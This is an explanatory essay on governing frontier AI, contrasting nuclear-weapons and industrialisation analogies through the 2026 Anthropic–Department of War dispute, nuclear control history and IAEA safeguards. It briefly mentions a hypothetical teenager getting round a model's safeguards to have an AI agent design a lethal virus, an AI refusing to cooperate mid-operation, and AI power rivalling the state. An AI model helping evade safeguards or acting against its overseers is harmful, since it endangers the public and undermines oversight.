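# Should frontier AI be governed like nuclear weapons or like industrialisation?

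## What are the two analogies, and what are they used to argue?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few private companies develop it, and people disagree about who should control it. Much of that disagreement draws on two historical comparisons. Some people compare frontier AI to nuclear weapons and conclude that the state must control it. Others compare it to industrialisation, a general change in how people make and do nearly everything, and conclude that the law should forbid particular harmful uses and leave control of the technology widely distributed.

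Both comparisons came up during a dispute in February and March 2026 between the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the department did with the model.

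In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. In a statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. The court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the department's position that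 it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

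Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and it has won in one and lost in the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026), and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She also noted that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, and agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

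The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin's statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court covers the risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. So the majority did not need to find malice. Claude's possible refusal to cooperate in the middle of an operation was enough, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026); the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The two courts also disagree outright about motive. The majority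 held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, one designation is void and the other is in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the second as an active requirement.

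Both sides accept that the department may buy its AI from someone else. Lin called that undisputed, and Amodei had offered to help move the department off Claude. The two sides disagree about what a government may do to a company that builds something very powerful and will not sell it on the government's terms.

### Three positions

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, answered with the nuclear comparison, arguing that no state would let a private maker of nuclear weapons dictate terms to its military. He was talking about where AI is heading, and he granted that today's models are nowhere near rivalling the US armed forces. In January Anthropic's Amodei had said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Thompson asked what follows if one takes that literally. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon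 In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank similarly cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the case. On this view, anyone who tells the public that a technology could be as dangerous as the bomb has conceded that it can't stay under private control.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who joined a brief on Anthropic's side in the appeals court, rejected that comparison in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argued that a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. Economists would call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Some factories could make shells, but free societies did not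 hand every factory to their governments. If that is the right precedent, AI's importance is not in itself an argument for state command. It may even be an argument against, because the government would then control something used in nearly every trade.

Patel concluded from this that the law should ban specific destructive end uses, a policy that a person can accept without accepting the history. An end-use ban forbids a particular harmful act but leaves making, owning and selling the technology legal. Launching a cyberattack would be a crime whether a person or an AI system carried it out, but training a model that could launch one would not. Such bans are appealing because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for peaceful or harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find a hole in a company's software for an engineer to patch can also find it for a thief.

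This third position does not belong to either camp. Thompson compares AI to nuclear weapons, but he also wants new laws to deal with AI surveillance. Anthropic's two restrictions were also limits on end use, and the company wrote them into a contract because, at least on surveillance, it thought the law had left a gap. So part of the disagreement is about who gets to write such limits. A person can think both of Anthropic's limits are wise and still want Congress, rather than a company, to impose them.

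### What "like nuclear weapons" can mean

People who want AI controlled "like nuclear weapons" may mean any of four policies, and it is easy to argue for one and end up with another.

State ownership is the most drastic option. Governments own nuclear weapons and decide who builds them. The equivalent for AI would be a state takeover, in which governments own AI developers or have legal command over what they build and whom they serve. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a move in this direction, because it would have forced Anthropic to serve a customer on that customer's terms. The supply chain designation instead pushed the company away from the military, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting that its AI is a superweapon.

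Licensing leaves the technology in private hands, under a regulator who can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. The precedent is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Anthropic has suggested a similar approach. Patel quotes its safety roadmap as saying that the right model for the most advanced systems may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to the current treatment of software. A company can hold that view and oppose state ownership without contradicting itself.

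Non-proliferation policy aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders. In the nuclear case, the holders that matter are states, and the policy works largely by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The AI counterpart is control over advanced chips. Of the items on the list, Amodei's North Korea remark was an argument only for non-proliferation.

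Deterrence accepts that rivals have the capability, or may soon get it, and tries to prevent its worst uses by making the consequences too severe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to adapt mutual assured destruction to AI. Each power would leave its AI infrastructure exposed to attack by the others, so that none would dare try to seize dominance.

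Thompson's argument shows how a case for export control can turn into a case for state command. Amodei said that certain chips must not go to China, and Thompson replied that a company which talks about AI in this way cannot expect to keep control of it at home. That may be true, but it does not follow from Amodei's claim. A country can refuse to export something and still let private firms make it, as the United States does with many weapons. Thompson's conclusion depends on a further premise he supplies, that no state can tolerate a power base able to rival its own military. That premise needs its own justification, because the remark about North Korea does not support it.

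### How to test an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy starts with a case whose history people know and a new case whose history they don't. The two share some property. In the old case a certain outcome followed, or a certain policy worked, and the argument carries that result over to the new one. Merely counting resemblances gets nowhere, because any two large technologies resemble each other in dozens of ways. What matters is whether the shared property did the work. Three questions bring this out:

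1. Which property do the two cases share?
2. Did that property produce the historical outcome?
3. Does some difference between the cases block the inference?

A modest example of the nuclear analogy is the proposal by some researchers that AI developers should report accidents and near-misses, as operators of nuclear power stations do. Both run complicated systems in which small failures can be early signs of large ones, and both have reasons to keep quiet about those failures. Hatz describes reporting and investigation as crucial to safety improvement in nuclear power and aviation. This is some evidence that a duty to report makes reactors safer and can work in other industries, though better engineering must explain part of the improvement.

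The answer to the third question depends on how the AI model is released. Regulators know who operates every reactor, and a company that runs its own model on its own servers is in much the same position as a reactor operator. But when a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify it. Thousands of people may be running such an open-weight model, and no regulator has a list of them. So the inference holds for companies that run models on their own servers, but for open-weight models it holds only until release. A smaller difference is that engineers know fairly well what counts as an incident at a reactor, while for AI somebody still has to decide. This is why one of the works Hatz reviews advises developers to settle the list of reportable events in advance.

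Like this one, a good analogy often turns out, when tested, to hold for only part of the new case. A sweeping conclusion ("AI is like the bomb, so the state must own it") has to pass all three questions for everything it covers.

### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has done the fullest review of how scholars use the nuclear comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain for lessons. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without really engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications, such as AI-enabled weapons.

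She sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the first years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early attempts at international control, for clues about how societies begin to manage a new technology. Others are about strategy and security between states, including deterrence and the control of chips. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, very often an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The last and newest group concerns safety regulation within a country, including risk thresholds, oversight bodies, liability and incident reporting. None of the four groups is about a government taking over its own country's AI companies, although Hatz does mention calls for a new Manhattan Project. Thompson's question, which the Anthropic dispute raised, is therefore not a focus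 of this literature.

Hatz reports that even scholars who find the nuclear comparison useful tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system.

Her central finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply a vocabulary, such as deterrence theory, for saying exactly how AI differs from nuclear weapons. It can make bold proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. It can also serve as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such a body, and one study in the review attributes this to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not join an arrangement that freezes one country's lead.

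A warning doesn't require as close a similarity between cases as a blueprint does, but getting the cause right matters just as much. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about perceived unfairness only if that unfairness caused it, and other historians in the same review also blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics.

The review is also skewed because Hatz included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so nearly everyone in her sample had already decided that the comparison was worth making. Her 43 works can show what people use the comparison for but not how often it misleads them, and she does not claim otherwise. Some of those scholars raise the more basic problem that nuclear weapons have arrived only once, and nobody can rerun history to see which decisions made the difference.

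## How were nuclear weapons and nuclear energy brought under control?

The US government owned its nuclear weapons programme from the start, so it never had to take over a private industry. President Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in December 1941, and the army ran it in secret with public money. Companies did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built the reactors at Hanford in Washington State that made plutonium, for a fee of one dollar above its costs. But the government owned the plants, the uranium and the bombs, and it was the only customer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology throughout its first decades. So Congress later debated how far to let private firms in.

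### Different rules for weapons and power stations

In October 1945 the U.S. military backed a bill to regulate atomic energy at home. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which put civilians in charge, became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and a programme of government control over "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". Companies could not own this material or sell atomic power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors today, describes the result as "a virtual Government monopoly".

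Information about bomb design or making fissile material was secret by default. It was "restricted data" from the moment anyone wrote it down until the commission released it. Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material, and compensated the owners. It took all these powers while conceding, in the Act's opening lines, that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

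The ban on commercial nuclear power lasted eight years. Officials had kept business out because of the Cold War, but by 1954 they were letting it in because they did not want the Soviet Union to lead in peaceful nuclear energy. U.S. Congress (1954) replaced the first Act with a licensing system. A company could now build a reactor with a construction permit and run it with a licence. The commission could revoke the licence, and the law provided for hearings and court review.

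The government still owned the fuel, though, and leased it to the operators. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law that let private companies own fissile material, and from 1973 companies that ran power reactors had to own their fuel. According to NRC's *History*, the commission had to encourage nuclear power and also regulate its safety, without burdening the new industry so heavily that it could not grow. Critics thought the commission could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing work to the NRC.

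None of this loosened the government's hold on weapons. By the mid-1960s an American electricity company could own a reactor and the uranium inside it, but no company could own a bomb. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the 1954 Act left the rules on making and holding weapons substantially unchanged. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military took custody of nearly every weapon, but it could not use one without the president's authority.

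Congress could draw that line because reactor fuel and bomb material are physically different. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it much further. The government kept enrichment to itself until the 1990s, so a company could own reactor fuel without being close to having a weapon.

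### Why international ownership failed

In September 1944, two of the American government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that an American nuclear monopoly would not last, because other countries could catch up within four years and the United States could not control the world's supply of raw materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year later than they had estimated.

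The most detailed plan for preventing an arms race was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. The State Department commissioned it, and a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. The panel thought inspection alone would not be enough, because if each country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to catch a government cheating inside facilities it controlled. So the panel proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the raw material and run every activity that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep civilian power stations, fuelled with material that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. The panel was wrong to think this was possible.

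The panel also planned for the agreement's possible collapse. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize those on their own, so no country would start the new arms race far ahead.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, changed it in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. His version also returned mining and refining to private industry and began the process with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, since the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the outset while the United States could still have withdrawn and kept its bombs.

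Baruch introduced the plan on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal.

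Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up on the idea and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet diplomats were doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme. The quarrel over the veto, which Baruch emphasised, probably mattered little, because the only real sanction against a country that broke the agreement was war, and a veto would not have prevented one. This account is less certain about the Soviet side than the American side, because historians have had less Soviet evidence.

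The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes during the talks. Their combined arsenal grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments eventually agreed on a much more modest arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It left existing arsenals in place and was meant to prevent new ones. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

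The treaty is a bargain between the two classes. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The rest promise not to acquire them, and to let IAEA inspectors check. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to share in the equipment and knowledge for it. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The non-nuclear states have complained ever since that the five have not kept this last promise.

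Washington and Moscow reached no agreement in 1946 but agreed on the treaty in 1968. Hatz reports one explanation, that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in limiting further spread. This fits the treaty's terms, which didn't require either superpower to surrender a weapon or go first. Each also stood to lose if more countries got the bomb.

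The treaty also bars its members from exporting fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA inspection. In 1974 India, which had not joined, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules about what they will sell and to whom. In the 1990s they extended the rules to dual-use equipment such as precision machine tools. The group works by consensus, and because its rules are not a treaty, each government has to enforce them through its own export laws.

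### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They resemble a bank audit, with kilograms of uranium and plutonium in place of money, and they work in roughly this order:

1. **Declaration.** The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material and facilities it has. For a new plant, it sends the design before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put cameras and seals.
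2. **Accounting.** The operator divides the plant into areas and records every transfer in or out of each one. From time to time staff measure everything actually there and compare it with the books. The government reports the results to the IAEA.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports. They count and measure material themselves, take samples for laboratory analysis, and check that nobody has tampered with their seals and cameras.

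The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. IAEA (2022), its glossary of safeguards terms, sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that the significant quantity is a planning figure that allows for losses in manufacturing. A skilled designer could make a bomb with less, although people often take the figure for the minimum needed.

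Inspectors also have to notice that material has been diverted before it can be made into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, or in one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the estimate is three to twelve months. So the closer material is to being usable in a weapon, the more often inspectors need to check it.

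Accounting for nuclear material is simple at an ordinary reactor, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that people can count, and a missing one means something is wrong. It's harder at plants that handle material as powder or liquid, because some of it sticks to the pipes and instruments aren't perfectly accurate. The records at these plants never exactly match the measurements, and the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

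An imaginary plant separates plutonium from spent fuel. It begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg, so by its books it should have 110 kg. Staff measure the stock and find 104 kg.

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 100 + 800 − 790 − 104 = 6 kg

Six kilograms is three-quarters of a significant quantity. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% (one standard deviation) when a plant of this kind closes its accounts, or about 8 kg for 800 kg of material. If errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 6 kg or more would appear in more than one year in five even if nothing had been stolen.

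Suppose inspectors raise the alarm only for a gap so big that chance would produce it one year in twenty, which here means about 13 kg. Someone who took a full significant quantity of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about one time in four. At a plant a quarter of the size, the same 1% error is 2 kg and the alarm threshold drops to about 3.3 kg, so inspectors would catch the same theft about 99 times in 100. Accounting of this kind works well at small plants and poorly at very large ones. One remedy is to draw up the balance much more often than once a year, so that less material passes through between checks. Seals and cameras also help, because they can show that someone has moved material even when the loss is too small for the accounting to detect.

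Even perfect accounts would cover only what a government has declared. They could not reveal a plant that inspectors had never heard of.

### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

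The treaty was not the only reason fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had feared. He may have been too pessimistic. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection and less reason to want one, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop when they began working towards one. But the treaty gave governments a way to assure their neighbours that they weren't building a bomb, which removed one reason for the neighbours to build their own.

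India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors there see only particular facilities and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection voluntarily, and the IAEA's conclusion for them for 2024 covered only material "in selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA's checks are therefore among the least complete in the countries with the most nuclear weapons.

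The IAEA used to check whether countries' declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found the material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at sites it had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a government supplies much more information and lets inspectors visit more places. It binds only countries that choose to accept it.

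Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but this did not stop it from building a bomb. In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea spent the next decade bargaining over access, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA cannot punish countries itself. Its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force if its members agree.

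Iran went through that process. An exiled opposition group revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 although the IAEA was still finding Iran in compliance, and Iran then began to break the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

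A. Q. Khan's network got around the export rules. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He helped Pakistan build its bomb, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. The network operated for well over a decade before Western governments broke it up in 2003 and 2004. Many of the parts it traded looked like ordinary industrial goods, and some of its suppliers were in countries with weak export controls.

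### What made control possible

Nuclear weapons could be controlled mainly because nobody can make one without fissile material, which is hard to produce. A country that starts from natural uranium needs about ten tonnes of it for one significant quantity, and then either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium. These are big projects that take years and need specialised equipment. Even Khan's customers could not skip this stage. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but it had not produced any highly enriched uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003. Inspectors can also audit fissile material because it can be weighed, which would have been impossible if the essential ingredient had been a set of drawings.

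Early control also had little economic impact. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that in the 1940s nuclear technology existed in only a few places and had no clear economic value, and that governments could control its supply chain without disrupting much industry. When Congress banned private atomic power in 1946, no companies were producing it. By the time some were, the weapons programme already had its own plants and rules.

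The danger was also unusually obvious. Everyone had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, and a nuclear test is difficult to hide. Governments could recognise the risk without relying on theory, though they disagreed bitterly about what to do.

Most of these conditions already held in 1946, when uranium was as hard to enrich as it would ever be and Hiroshima had been bombed less than a year earlier, but international control still failed. By 1968, the two strongest powers had come to share a goal that required them to give up very little, and they had allies who would go without a bomb in exchange for protection. The scarcity of fissile material made a treaty enforceable, at least most of the time, but it took more than twenty years and an arms race before both superpowers were willing to sign one.

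## Why control frontier AI like nuclear weapons?

People who want the state to control frontier AI reason in roughly these steps:

1. Frontier AI is becoming so powerful that whoever controls it could defy a government, or kill people on the scale of a nuclear weapon.
2. No private company or person should hold that much power, which is why the law has never let a company own a bomb.
3. The government is a better holder than the companies.
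4. So the government should own frontier AI or have legal command over it.

Few supporters defend all four steps, and they don't all want the same policy.

### Where the supporters differ

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson makes an argument about power that he says would hold even for someone with no faith in American democracy. He thinks international law binds only those countries that somebody stronger can force to obey, and he applies the same reasoning to Anthropic, whose technology might one day rival an army. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. In the first case, Anthropic could stay privately owned.

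Thompson also favours open-weight models, which a strict nuclear policy would forbid, just as governments keep warhead designs secret. He argues that if all AI were closed, its owners would have unimaginable power, that other people have strong incentives to build models anyway, and that the best defence against AI will be more AI. He also opposes cutting China off from advanced chips, partly because a China without AI would have less to lose by destroying the Taiwanese factories that supply everyone else. Thompson can avoid contradicting himself because he fears one company becoming more powerful than the state, which is less likely if many people have the technology. But his position depends on AI being about as good at defence as at attack.

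The economics writer Noah Smith turns Thompson's prediction into a principle in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force, because a government that a private army can beat cannot make laws or protect anyone. In his view, if one company had sole control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies each had one, their chief executives would be warlords. Smith sees "no third option" for companies besides submitting to the nation-state or trying to overthrow it.

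Smith says Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. He is slightly wrong about tanks, because federal law lets a private owner register the main gun as a "destructive device" if the government approves. The state therefore controls even tanks through licensing rather than by owning them all.

Smith's second argument is that companies sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to almost anyone, even though agents could soon be more dangerous than any gun. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round a model's safeguards (the developer's refusal training, filters and monitoring) and has an agent design a lethal virus and order it from a laboratory. Smith concedes that cars can also kill a crowd, and that people may own them because the economy depends on them. But he suspects the main reason governments have not treated agents as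 weapons is that nobody had yet used one that way.

A state takeover would not stop this teenager if the government then sold access to the same agents. Licences for users and checks at the laboratories would address the problem more directly, and neither requires the government to own an AI company. So Smith's first argument is for controlling developers, and his second is for controlling users. He and Thompson disagree sharply on the second, because an open-weight model would give the teenager the weapon with nobody monitoring its use.

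Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government AI project in his June 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Dwarkesh Podcast quotes, he wrote that it was "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He compared this to building the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a partnership with the leading AI companies similar to the Pentagon's partnerships with aircraft makers.

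One of his reasons was security. He thought private companies could not protect their model weights and research secrets from Chinese spies. That is a good reason for the government to help guard the companies, but the Manhattan Project shows that state ownership does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) makes a more limited security argument. It argues that Washington should treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision, but it would leave the companies private.

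Aschenbrenner's other reason was the chain of command. Somebody has to decide what a superintelligence may do, and he preferred a government bound by a constitution, courts and established military procedures to a company's chief executive acting alone. The nuclear chain of command protects against a general or a contractor who wants to start a war, but much less against a reckless president, because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

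Support for a takeover also comes from the left. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to "oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not legalise harm below it. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should help set the threshold for its own products.

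Ackerman also isn't sure the danger is real. He notes that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and he wonders whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud to inflate their share prices. If it's fraud, the comparison with weapons of mass destruction fails. He would distrust the owners either way, but distrust alone would also justify nationalising many companies whose products are nothing like weapons.

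### What AI executives have said

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. Amodei made his remark about North Korea in January 2026, when the United States was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Smith based his story of the teenager on an essay in which Amodei worried that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained weapons scientist.

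None of these statements included a call for public ownership. OpenAI's leaders wanted international inspection and Amodei wanted export controls, both of which would leave their companies in business.

The warnings are also mixed evidence of danger. Executives know their models better than outsiders do, and a company that calls its product dangerous invites regulation. But it may be trying to impress investors, as Ackerman suspects, so tests by people with no stake in the company should count for more than its warnings.

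Officials have started using the warnings against the companies. Emil Michael, the defence official who pushed for Anthropic's supply chain designation, said in October that AI companies that call for stricter rules are like drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News.

### From "states will" to "states should"

Thompson's prediction that no state will tolerate a company able to defy its army does not justify a takeover, even if it is correct. Governments also tend to spy on their opponents when they can, and that tendency does not justify the spying. But if a takeover is likely, Congress would do better to write rules for it in advance than to leave the president to improvise in a crisis.

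So far the US government has not taken over any AI company. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and in October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Thompson's prediction was about far more powerful AI than today's, so this doesn't refute it.

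Smith does supply a moral premise, that people need a government strong enough to enforce the law. This requires the government to be able to stop a company from using AI to overpower it, but doesn't by itself justify government ownership. Inspecting the company, halting a dangerous model and prosecuting anyone who builds a private army might be enough, depending on how quickly AI could give its owner a decisive advantage. A regulator would have time to act if this took years, but if it took days, the first sign of trouble might come too late, and the case for direct control in advance would be much stronger.

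Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Noah Smith quotes at length on his blog Noahpinion, agrees with the government that companies probably shouldn't use contracts to set policy for the military. But he thinks the government should have cancelled the contract and said why. By threatening to ruin Anthropic, he argues, it gave every other business reason to think its property is safe only until the government wants it. Smith answers that law and property rights don't settle a question about the monopoly on force. But in this case the military could buy AI elsewhere, and a company doesn't challenge that monopoly by declining a customer.

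### What powers the government already has

A president would almost certainly need Congress's approval to take over an AI company outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without an Act of Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the AI company's owners. A president has several ways to pressure a company without taking it over.

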